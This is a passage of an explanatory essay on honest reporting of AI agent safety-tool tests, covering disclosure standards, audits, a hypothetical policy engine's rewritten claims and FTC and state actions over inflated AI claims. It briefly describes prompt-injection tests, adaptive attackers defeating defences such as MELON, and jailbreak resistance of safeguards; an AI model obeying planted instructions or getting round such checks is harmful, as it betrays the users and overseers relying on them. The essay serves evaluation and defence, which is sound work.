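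*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers further towards the finished product. It compared the output of matched developers as they adopted three generations of AI tools. The number of saved changes to code rose by a cumulative 40%, 140% and 180% with successive generations. The business school MIT Sloan reports in a September summary that the 180% increase came with 50% more projects and 30% more releases. More apps appeared in the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match.

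Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because someone still has to decide what to build, check it and release it. Faster coding mostly means more code waits for those steps. The apparent gain therefore depends on which step one measures. From the same study, Quartz (2026) reported 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. A seller of coding tools could cite either figure, but the larger one measures output that users are less likely to notice.

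The comparison with programmers suggests only that activity and satisfaction are not outcomes. It doesn't show that safety tools don't work, because programmers aren't agents and writing code is a different kind of task from avoiding harm. A policy engine's dashboard may count a million checked actions and 5,000 blocked ones, and employees may say in a survey that they trust the agent more, but the company still needs to know how much money went to the wrong people and how much work the agent finished.

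### Projects too small for a trial

The maintainer of a small open-source tool might object that only companies with budgets can afford trials. Even large trials can give imprecise estimates. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and found that an AI coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46% (standard error 10.3 points). One person working at weekends can't run trials of that size, and a rule that only large vendors may report results would be bad for everyone.

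A paired test is much easier to run with agents than with people. A tester can reset an agent and give it the same task as often as necessary, but a programmer who has already solved a problem can't approach it fresh. People may also refuse to join the group without the tool. Running 50 tasks with and without a policy engine takes 100 runs, which many small projects can afford. The result would be imprecise, but it would be enough to detect an engine that blocks a third of legitimate work.

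A project that can't do even that can make a narrower claim. "Blocks payments above the limit you set, if they pass through the engine" needs only ordinary software tests. "Three users told us it caught mistakes" is fine as a report of what those users said. METR (2026), reporting on its own survey of AI users, calls surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, since they are cheap but people find it hard to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The maintainer needs a comparison only to claim that the tool makes agents safer or more productive, or that it beats the alternatives.

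## How a faithful report is written

A maintainer who writes "blocks payments above the limit you set, if they pass through the engine" says what was measured and claims no more than the test showed. Large vendors should do the same, because a reader who sees "blocks 95% of attacks" has to guess what the attacks were, and will probably picture attacks on her own agent. The toolmaker knows what the test contained, so it can easily prevent this mistake.

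A sentence breaks the rule if it could be false even when every result in the test is correct. A toolmaker can write "blocked 190 of the 200 attacks we wrote", but "blocks 95% of attacks" breaks the rule because the next 200 attacks may be different. Buyers also need predictions, and the rule allows a toolmaker to write "we expect similar results on other email agents" if readers can see that this is a prediction and what supports it.

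### What to disclose

To judge how far a result applies to her own agent, a reader needs to know:

1. The version and configuration of everything that ran, including the tool, its rules or settings, the model, the harness and any other safeguards.
2. The number of attacks and legitimate cases, and where they came from.
3. The scoring rule: what counted as a failure, who or what judged it, and how often the judge agreed with people.
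4. The attacker's knowledge, number of attempts and budget.
5. The baseline, with the full text of any instruction that served as one.
6. Both error rates, meaning the attacks that the tool missed and the legitimate actions that it wrongly blocked.
7. The effect on legitimate work: how many tasks the agent finished with and without the tool, and what the tool added in delay and cost.
8. The uncertainty, with the number of runs, including any before the published one.
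9. The exclusions, both risks that nobody tested and runs that the testers dropped.
10. Who ran the test and who paid for it.

No published standard asks for all of this, but several ask for large parts of it.

### STREAM

The most detailed reporting standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025), which covers tests of whether an AI model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. These tests of models raise the same problem as tests of safety tools, because a company tests its own product and publishes a number that outsiders can't check. The standard has 28 criteria, which the team revised after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

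| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, and whether anyone checked an automated grader against people |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were on, and how hard the testers tried to get around them |
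| Model performance | 3 | A confidence interval and the number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | How well human experts did, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

Not all 28 criteria apply to any one test, since some are alternatives for human and automated grading. A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. For uncertainty, the minimum is giving a confidence interval or a similar measure, and a full point also requires stating the number of runs. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders have enough information to scrutinise a test only if the report satisfies every criterion that applies. They also stress that the points are for reporting alone, so a report on a badly designed test can get full marks if it makes the test's flaws visible.

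Toolmakers could copy several of the standard's criteria directly, such as saying in advance what each result would mean. In one of the standard's example answers, the testers tell an outside party before the test that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. The maker of a classifier could announce before testing that it will call the product ineffective if more than 10% of attacks succeed. It would then be hard for the maker to present a 15% success rate for attacks as a good result.

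A faithful report also explains any change to a public benchmark. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used a laboratory benchmark called ProtocolQA but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues say that such changes can improve a test, but outsiders can't follow them without good documentation. The same applies to a toolmaker who quotes an AgentDojo score after rewriting the attacks.

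*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to the reports on o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Each report contained useful details that the other two lacked. All three came out before the standard, so they can't show whether it has changed reporting.

### Two checklists for benchmark designers

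Yu and colleagues turned their review's findings into ten recommendations with 37 checklist items. The recommendations cover which risks a benchmark includes, how it measures the size of a risk, and whether its scores relate to real use. Many of the items would also suit a toolmaker's report. Testers should record the date and settings of each model they used, keep the exact version of the judge and its grading guide, and say whether the prompts came from real users, researchers or a language model. They should also say whether they tested a model alone or a whole system.

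A less familiar part of a faithful report is the safety margin. Engineers design structures to bear more than the expected load. Similarly, Yu and colleagues suggest treating the failure rate on a test as a lower bound on the rate in use, and adding an explicit margin for untested situations. A toolmaker whose tool fails 5% of the time in tests might advise customers to plan for 10%. It's unclear how to choose the margin, though, and Yu and colleagues mention only expert judgement and an organisation's tolerance for risk.

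They applied the checklist to AIR 2024, the benchmark of refusals described earlier. It fully met seven of the 37 items, partly met 15 and missed 15. AIR 2024 is a careful benchmark. Its makers based it on eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and found that the most comprehensive of three earlier benchmarks covered only 71% of their detailed risk categories. If AIR 2024 fully meets only about a fifth of the items, few toolmakers will meet them all, so the checklist is more useful as a list of options to choose from than as a standard to meet in full.

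Li and colleagues propose a shorter minimum for agent-safety benchmarks. It has eight items:

- the threat, and how much authority the agent has
- how realistic the environment is
- a score that combines safety with useful work
- how often the agent refuses harmless tasks
- harm scores weighted by severity
- variation between runs, with 95% confidence intervals
- how the testers checked any language model judge
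- the correlation with general capability

These items address gaps in existing benchmarks. Of the 40 benchmarks in the survey, only three combine safety and usefulness in one score, one measures excessive refusal, and two weight harms by severity. The list doesn't include the number of test cases, although Li and colleagues complain that 26 of the 45 benchmarks and related resources they catalogued omit the number of tasks or tools.

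### Where the standards agree

The table compares the ten disclosures with the three standards. "Partly" is a matter of judgement in several places.

| Disclosure | McCaslin and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Number and origin of cases | Yes | Origin only | No |
| Scoring rule | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Attacker and budget | Yes | No | Partly |
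| Baseline | Partly | No | No |
| Both error rates | No | No | Yes |
| Effect on legitimate work | No | No | Yes |
| Uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exclusions | Partly | Yes | No |
| Who ran and paid for the test | Partly | No | No |

All three call for a measure of uncertainty, and all call for testers to check or document their judgments. They differ otherwise, mostly because they have different purposes. False positives matter little in a test of whether a model knows how to make a weapon, but too many of them make a policy engine unusable. STREAM's baseline is usually a group of human experts, whereas a buyer of a safety tool wants a comparison with the same agent without the tool. Another STREAM criterion comes close to this by requiring testers to report results with different safeguards or say that they have none.

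None of the three requires a report to compare the tool with the best alternative or to give the number of earlier attempts at the test. Under STREAM, a report should state the number of runs behind the published statistic, so a toolmaker who ran a test ten times and published the best run could truthfully write "one".

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* is a closer model for reporting on safety tools because it concerns the safeguards themselves. It recommends that companies report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with a breakdown by type of biological risk and the false positive rate on harmless prompts. A standard for agent tools could start from the same two requirements and add a measure of how much of its work the agent finishes.

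### What an outsider adds

*Audit Cards* (2025) addresses the gap in the table's last row. It recommends reporting the context of an evaluation, including the evaluators' expertise and track record, what access and resources they had, how the company chose them, and who paid them. Readers can use these details to spot testers who depend on the toolmaker for their next contract or who had only an afternoon to find weaknesses. It also recommends including contact details and a way to submit corrections.

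Disclosure still lets the toolmaker choose what to disclose. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that disclosure isn't enough for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because some details have to stay confidential and the public rarely learns whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They propose audits in which independent experts get secure access to non-public information, check the company's claims and choose their own measures. An auditor of a safety tool could likewise find the nine unpublished runs, write new attacks and read the transcripts of the runs that the toolmaker dropped.

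Audits differ in how much they can establish, so Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception, but levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. Readers who see "independently audited" today should therefore assume the auditors took some things on trust.

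An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions are no longer met. A finding about a policy engine might hold for one version with one set of rules, and expire when the customer changes either.

Auditors can have conflicts of interest too, especially if the company they audit pays them. The proposed remedies include mandatory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. The proposal may have a similar conflict, since several of its co-authors work at organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from more demand for audits.

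SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, publishes its own report or statement alongside the AI company's where publication is appropriate, so that nobody takes the results out of context. It also corrects its mistakes publicly. In one assessment of OpenAI models, SecureBio wrote that it hadn't systematically tested how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, and was therefore uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get around them. It disclosed the omission beside the conclusion it weakens, so readers are unlikely to miss it.

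Most makers of agent safety tools are too small for a full audit, but they could still ask someone with no stake in the product to rerun the test and publish the result, whatever it is. If nobody has rerun it, they can state in one sentence that they ran and paid for the test themselves.

### Four headlines rewritten

Suppose a small company sells a policy engine called Gatepost. The company has run several tests on it and wants to use four common headlines. The right-hand column shows the claims the results would support.

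| Headline | Supported version |
|---|---|
| Covers 10 of 10 risks | By our own assessment, Gatepost has a feature aimed at each of the ten risks on OWASP's December 2025 list for agents. We have measured how many attacks it stops for only one of them, tool misuse. |
| 0% violations | In 45 runs with adversarial prompts, our test agent carried out no action that our sample rules forbid. The underlying rate could be as high as 6%. |
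| Blocks 95% of attacks | Gatepost blocked 190 of 200 malicious payments and emails that we wrote before the test, and 20 of 1,000 legitimate ones. We did not revise the attacks to get around it. |
| Makes agents safer | On 200 invoice tasks, our test agent sent money or data to the wrong party in 40 tasks with Gatepost and 60 with only a written instruction. It finished 151 tasks, down from 160. |

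The new version of the first headline replaces "covers" with "has a feature aimed at" because the company has only matched features to risks. It also gives the edition of the list and identifies who did the matching. Its last sentence states that nine of the ten risks have no attack results.

A faithful report replaces "0% violations" with the count and states whose rules defined a violation. It uses "carried out" because the agent may have attempted forbidden actions that the engine stopped. The upper limit is rounded from the 6.4% calculated earlier for 0 of 45.

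Changing "blocks" to "blocked" turns a promise about all future attacks into a report of one test. The new sentence also includes the false positives and the fact that the attacks were fixed. The engine missed ten attacks but had no violations, which is possible if those ten used only actions that the rules allow. A reader who saw only the zero violations would not know that any attacks were missed.

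"Makes agents safer" needs the most revision because almost every word is too broad. "Agents" becomes one test agent on one type of task, and "safer" becomes a count of specific harms. The comparison with a written instruction shows what the engine adds beyond what customers could do for free, and the drop in finished tasks shows one of its drawbacks.

The supported versions are much longer than the headlines. If the company has room for only one line, it can leave out the numbers and describe what the product does: "Checks every tool call you route through it, and blocks those that break your rules." A customer can verify this with a few ordinary software tests.

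### A paragraph for the front page

A project's front page has more room. Gatepost's could read:

> Gatepost checks an agent's tool calls against rules you write and blocks those that break them. In June 2026 we tested version 2.1, with our sample rules, on 200 invoice tasks that we wrote ourselves. Fifty contained a planted instruction. With Gatepost, the agent sent money or data to the wrong party in 40 tasks, compared with 60 when it had only a written instruction to follow the rules (95% interval for the reduction: 4 to 16 percentage points). It finished 151 tasks, down from 160. In a separate test, Gatepost wrongly blocked 20 of 1,000 legitimate actions. We have not tested attackers who adapt to Gatepost. It cannot stop harmful actions that your rules allow, or actions that bypass it. We ran and paid for these tests. The results file lists the model, agent software, rules, prompts, scoring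 method and every run.

This takes under a minute to read and includes at least something on each of the ten disclosures. The technical details are in a file for people who want to repeat the test. It also includes the unflattering result that the agent still did harm in one task in five. A customer who reads that will probably keep a person in charge of large payments.

### A bold headline and a frank second page

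Some projects put a bold number on the front page and describe the limits accurately on another. For example, the front page of Microsoft's toolkit gives a figure of 0.00% violations, and a separate page describes the harm that the engine would allow.

Its defenders could reasonably say that nobody hid anything. The likely readers are developers and security staff, who know to read the documentation before installing something, and a front page can't hold every caveat. Microsoft's limitations page is also franker than most. If critics use such pages against the companies that write them, other companies may decide not to publish any.

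But professionals, too, sometimes rely on the headline figure alone. PolicyLayer treated the 0% as enough to settle whether such engines are worth building. The maxrave.dev post also repeated the project's figures, although its writer called the comparison a bold claim. Two blog posts can't show how most readers behave. In a larger example, the comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor's 7.8% spread widely even though ARC Prize had published the comparable score, 62.7%, on the same day.

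McCaslin and colleagues count information only if it is in the same document as the result, even if it is public elsewhere, so that readers have the evidence in one place and don't miss anything important. Under that rule, the front page would get no credit for an accurate limitations page.

Toolmakers can't be responsible for every misreading, however. METR called the data from its follow-up study of programmers an unreliable signal, but some people still shared the study as proof of an 18% speed-up. A fairer test is whether a headline would mislead somebody who copied it exactly and read nothing else. "0 of 45 test prompts led to an action our rules forbid" passes this test, but "0% violations" fails because most people would take it to mean that the agent did nothing wrong.

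The same test helps the writer decide what can go on the second page. The processor used to run the benchmark can go there, because few readers would think differently of the tool if they knew it. The use of the engine's own rules to define a violation belongs beside the number, because it would change many readers' view of the tool.

A frank limitations page is evidence of good faith, and also evidence that somebody at the company understood what the headline leaves out. In a large company, different people may have written the headline and the limitations page, so the mismatch may not be deliberate, and calling it a lie would usually be unfair. But the headline is still misleading, and lack of space is a poor excuse when a dozen extra words would fix it.

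### Attackers, costs and bolder rivals

Full disclosure can help attackers, which is a serious concern for some details. MELON was easier to break when the attacker knew its design, and a list of the attacks that got past a classifier would be very useful to criminals. But an attacker learns almost nothing from the false positive rate, the sample size or the name of whoever paid for the test.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, similarly sorts information about biological safety tests into three tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Key findings, results on public benchmarks and a study's limitations can be public. In-depth methods go to a trusted network, and specific vulnerabilities and private datasets stay private, although some items may move to another tier depending on the results. Under STREAM, a company can also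 omit a sensitive detail without losing credit if it gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party confirms this in the report.

Testers may also have a good reason to keep most test cases secret, since a company that sees them can tune its product to them. This is part of why SecureBio gives developers only overall statistics. A toolmaker can publish a few typical cases, say how many there are in total and let an outsider inspect the rest.

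A weaker objection is that this reporting takes too much effort or money. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for all their criteria, and many take only a few sentences. Yu and colleagues rate each of their items by the effort it takes, and reserve the highest rating for tracking how common each risk is in real use and for getting feedback from the communities affected. Toolmakers already have the information for most of the ten disclosures, because nobody can run a test without choosing a version, a set of cases and a scoring rule. Running a baseline, a test on legitimate work and a test against an adaptive attacker does cost money. A project that can't afford these can write "not tested" so that readers know they weren't run.

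The hardest objection to answer is that honest reporting loses sales. A buyer who compares a rival's "0% violations" with Gatepost's 40 harmful tasks in 200 may well choose the rival, even if the rival would have done worse on the same tasks. Gatepost then has less money to improve its product, and its competitors learn not to publish such numbers. Better wording can't solve this, because each company gains by making slightly bolder claims than its competitors.

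Buyers can change that incentive by asking every vendor for the same ten disclosures and treating a blank as a bad sign. Shared tests run by an outsider would help more, because vendors couldn't choose their own measures. For example, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models from ten major developers for both kinds of error, refusing harmless questions and answering dangerous ones. Refusal rates on the dangerous questions ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%. Whatever a developer claims, customers can look up how its model did on the same questions as its rivals. Until agent safety tools have a similar test, a company that reports faithfully risks losing business, and buyers who want honest numbers should be ready to reward companies whose faithful reports make them look worse.

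## When an inflated safety claim is unlawful

Regulators can act against some inflated safety claims. In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, applies the same test to AI products as to other products.

### A claim likely to mislead

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a policy statement that it still relies on. A practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

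- The seller says something, leaves something out or does something else that is likely to mislead.
- It would mislead a customer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the customer chooses or does.

The FTC doesn't have to show that anybody was misled. If reasonable customers could understand a claim in two ways, and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Suppose Gatepost's makers advertise "0% violations" based on 45 test runs. Some customers will take this as a test result, and others as a promise about their own agents. The first reading is true, but that wouldn't protect the company if the second is also reasonable. Materiality would be easy to show, because the FTC presumes that express claims are material, and usually presumes the same of claims about safety or effectiveness.

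When a seller addresses a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. For example, it judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. Gatepost's makers could fairly argue that security engineers won't take "zero" literally, because they know no software stops everything. But even an expert can't tell from "0% violations" that the engine's own rules defined what counted as a violation.

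The rule on omissions requires much less than the ten disclosures recommended earlier. Leaving something out is deceptive only if customers need it to avoid being misled, and the FTC says explicitly that some omissions are lawful even when the information would have helped. Gatepost's makers could probably leave out who paid for their test, but they would be at greater legal risk if they called the test independent. A false headline can be unlawful even if the limitations page is accurate, because reasonable customers may read only the headline.

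### Evidence before the claim

Under a second policy statement, from the FTC (1984), anyone who makes an objective claim about a product must also already have evidence that provides a "reasonable basis" for it. A true claim can therefore be unlawful. If Gatepost's makers advertised a 95% block rate in March without having tested anything, and measured 96% in June, they would still have broken the rule in March. The FTC might well not pursue them, because it can consider later evidence when choosing cases.

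If an advertisement claims a certain level of evidence, as in "tests prove", the seller must have at least that level. Otherwise, the evidence required depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

For agent safety tools, these factors conflict. A false claim could cost a customer its bank balance, which favors requiring strong evidence, but a serious adaptive attack is expensive to run, which favors requiring less. Expert opinion may matter most. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, a toolmaker that advertises protection against determined attackers based only on a fixed test might struggle to find an expert who calls that reasonable.

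Most customers for these tools are companies, and the FTC applies the same standards to claims made to them. The legal site Mondaq (2026) reports that many of the FTC's latest cases over exaggerated AI claims involved sales to other businesses. The FTC has also charged vendors that supplied deceptive marketing material for others to use. A toolmaker that gives resellers a slide reading "0% violations" could therefore be liable if the slide misleads the resellers' customers.

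### Four disputed figures

Workado advertised 98% accuracy for a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model was trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. On non-academic text written by AI, the model was right about 53% of the time. The FTC's complaint, as quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, alleges that the model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles and that Workado never tested whether it would be as accurate on the kind of text its customers submitted. The 98% figure may have been about right for abstracts, but Workado allegedly deceived customers by applying it to other kinds of text.

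The FTC's press release was a little imprecise about the 53%. In it, an official compared the detector to a coin toss, but the 53% seems to be the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught. If the detector never flagged human texts, it would be right on 76.5% of an equal mix of human and AI texts. It would match a coin toss only if it also flagged about 53% of human texts, and the FTC gives no false positive rate. The 98% claim would be far too high in either case.

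The FTC alleged that Evolv, which sells AI-powered weapons scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals, deceptively advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. According to the FTC, these claims couldn't all be true at one setting. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, presumably meaning the scanner flagged half of the people who carried no weapon. A customer whose guards have to search half the visitors won't save much labour. The maker of a policy engine could mislead in the same way by reporting the block rate from a strict set of rules and the false positive rate from a lenient one.

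Evolv had also advertised a report from a sports security centre as the work of a "fully independent" third party. According to Ferguson (2024), *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped to design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at its conferences. The test might still have been good, but a buyer who knew these facts would probably have given it less weight.

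IntelliVision sold face recognition software to manufacturers and other businesses, and claimed it had "zero gender or racial bias". According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company had no tests to support this. It had submitted its algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and NIST's published results showed error rates that differed by sex and region of birth. The company also claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, but in December 2023 its algorithms weren't among the 100 in NIST's tests that least often failed to match two images of the same person. The "millions of faces" in its training data were images of about 100,000 people and software-made variants of those images.

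The FTC alleged that the accuracy and training claims were false or misleading, but that the bias claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. Including "unsubstantiated" meant that the FTC could win on the bias claims without proving any bias. No finite test could have established zero bias, for the same reason that 0 of 45 doesn't establish zero violations.

The fourth case is closest to safety benchmarks, because the advertised figure was an error rate. Pieces Technologies makes software that drafts clinical summaries for hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, and that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product. The law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes the same figure as a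 "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. Texas considered the figure "likely inaccurate" and said the claims may have violated its consumer protection law.

By the rule of three, a company would need about 300,000 checked outputs without a single severe error to support a rate below 1 in 100,000. Pieces had generated enough summaries, more than 5.4 million, but someone would have had to check about one in eighteen of them. The unit matters too, because if the rate were per sentence and a summary had 20 sentences, up to 1 summary in 5,000 could contain a severe error. The company would also need to define "severe" for the rate to have a clear meaning.

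### What the settlements decided

All four cases ended in settlements:

| Company | Main terms | Admitted or proved |
|---|---|---|
| Workado | No claims of effectiveness without reliable evidence; notice to customers; compliance reports | No trial, and no admission in the FTC's announcements |
| Evolv | No misleading or unsupported performance claims; some schools may cancel contracts | Neither admitted nor denied |
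| IntelliVision | No claims about accuracy or lack of bias without reliable testing | No trial, and no admission in the FTC's announcements |
| Pieces | Define advertised metrics, or have an outside auditor substantiate them | Company denies wrongdoing |

The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law, which is a much lower standard than proof. These cases are good evidence of what regulators will challenge, but weaker evidence of what a court would decide. *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies*, in Sports Litigation Alert, quotes Evolv's co-founder as saying the company had admitted no wrongdoing and the FTC hadn't challenged the technology's fundamental effectiveness. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately.

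The orders give other companies some idea of what evidence the FTC wants. The court order in the Evolv case, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), defines reliable evidence as tests or other work that qualified people carried out and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. Evolv must also weigh that evidence against everything else known on the subject, so it can't rely on one favorable test and ignore unfavorable ones. Under its proposed order, Workado had to post a description of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim.

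The remedies are fairly mild. The FTC used to seek refunds under the part of the law it invoked against Evolv, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that this part allows only orders about future conduct. The order therefore let schools stop paying but did not refund what they had already paid. One commissioner thought even this went too far, and Ferguson, who supported the order, thought the FTC was "on the very edge of its authority". The order also excluded schools that had run a trial of at least 30 days before buying, bought 15 or more scanners, or bought more after using the first ones for over 45 days. These schools presumably had a better chance to find out how well the scanners worked.

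For a company in Workado's position, the larger threat is the civil penalty of up to $53,088 that each later violation of a final FTC order can bring.

### Enforcement since 2024

The FTC announced five AI cases in September 2024 under the name Operation AI Comply, and Mondaq counts more than a dozen cases over exaggerated AI claims in 2025. The change of administration doesn't seem to have ended this work. In April 2026 Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, told a Senate committee that pursuing deceptive companies helps the AI market grow.

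The Securities and Exchange Commission treats false statements about AI as possible investor fraud. The National Advertising Division, an industry body whose decisions have no legal force, has criticised productivity claims based on users' impressions instead of measurements. Programmers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed, which supports that criticism.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026), an Associated Press report in SecurityWeek. The FTC hasn't said whether the investigation concerns advertised safety results, and an investigation doesn't establish that a company broke the law.

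Two weeks later, on 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that they accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), they also allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. They want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims. Florida had sued OpenAI in June.

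None of this has been proved. OpenAI responds that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and keeps improving them. Some of the alleged incidents may predate the teen version it introduced in August, though the states doubt that this version is any safer.

The suits differ from the four settlements because they dispute a claim about "adequate" testing rather than a percentage. A court can compare 98% with 53%, but to judge this claim it would first have to decide what "adequate" means. The states also make many other allegations, including dangerous medical advice, emotional manipulation and unlawful collection of children's data. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that Arkansas also wants limits on advanced AI testing and on self-improving models. OpenAI could lose on some of these points even if no court rules on how a company may describe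 its safety tests.

### The FTC's draft on accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC published a draft policy statement on AI and accuracy. It addresses companies that secretly steer their AI systems' answers, not advertised error rates. The FTC's position is that customers expect an AI system to give the best answer it can, so a company deceives them if it covertly designs the system to serve some other aim. According to a separate article on the draft (Mondaq, 2026), ordinary hallucinations don't raise a legal problem by themselves, because they come from the limits of the technology and not from a deliberate choice. The draft also allows companies to impose limits that prevent cyberattacks.

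Under this draft, an agent therefore wouldn't break the law merely by making mistakes, nor would a policy engine merely by blocking hacking attempts. The ordinary deception test would still apply if Pieces had advertised one severe error in 100,000 while knowing the rate was one in 1,000, even though each hallucination was an unintentional technical failure.

The draft is mostly aimed at state laws, such as Colorado's, that the FTC thinks could push companies to alter accurate answers. In the FTC's view, obeying such a law is no defence to a charge of deception. A company could protect itself by disclosing that it steers the answers, but according to the National Law Review (2026) the disclosure would have to be prominent, and a line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. The draft was open for comment until 31 July and isn't binding. The claim that federal law overrides the state laws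 is largely untested.

### California's rule for the largest developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage it. Frontier developers are roughly those that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

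Under the law, a "catastrophic" risk is the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes harm from information that is already public in similar form, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute.

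California's rule exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A developer who sincerely believed, based on 20 easy prompts, that its model never attempts cyberattacks might meet the first condition but not the second. The FTC's three-part test has no good-faith exception. Only California's attorney general can enforce the state's rule, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers.

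Few makers of agent safety tools train models of that size, so SB 53 doesn't apply to most of them. Even for a large developer, it normally wouldn't cover a false figure for how often an agent pays forged invoices. Section 5 and state consumer law still apply to such claims.

### Praise, free tools and silence

The law is weakest against vague claims. The FTC generally doesn't pursue obvious exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. "The world's most trusted agent security" would probably be safe from challenge, while "blocks 95% of attacks" needs evidence. But when the maker of a television antenna defended the phrase "electronic miracle" as mere exaggeration, the FTC rejected the defence because the phrase added credibility to other inflated claims. "Makes agents safer" is harder to classify because it has no number in it, but many buyers would take it as a statement of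 fact.

Free open-source tools are a harder case because Section 5 applies to practices "in or affecting commerce", and the FTC's guidance is mostly about sellers and buyers. A company that gives away a policy engine to attract customers to its paid services is clearly engaged in commerce, but a student who publishes one as a hobby may not be. The FTC is also slower to act when a product is cheap, often bought and easy to evaluate. A free tool meets the first condition, but few users can evaluate its safety.

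The legal position is clearer for anyone who sells a product built on a free tool. According to CyberScoop, Workado took its model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and didn't build, train or fine-tune it. The FTC still took action against Workado over the 98% claim. A start-up that builds a paid product on an open-source policy engine and copies "0% violations" from the project's front page should expect to need its own evidence.

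A toolmaker's lawyer might therefore conclude, with some justification, that the safest course is to publish no figures. Silence is usually lawful, vague praise is hard to challenge, and a regulator can test a precise number. But if careful companies stopped publishing while careless ones carried on, buyers would be worse informed.

The cases don't support that much caution, though. The regulators challenged broad claims that allegedly went beyond the evidence, and none of the four companies was challenged for accurately reporting a modest result. "Blocked 190 of 200 attacks that we wrote" carries little legal risk if the company has the records. Pieces could keep advertising its rate if it defined the metric or had an auditor back it up, which is close to what a faithful report would contain. Regulators could help by saying plainly that an accurate count that states its limits is acceptable,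 even when the result is unflattering or a later test comes out worse.
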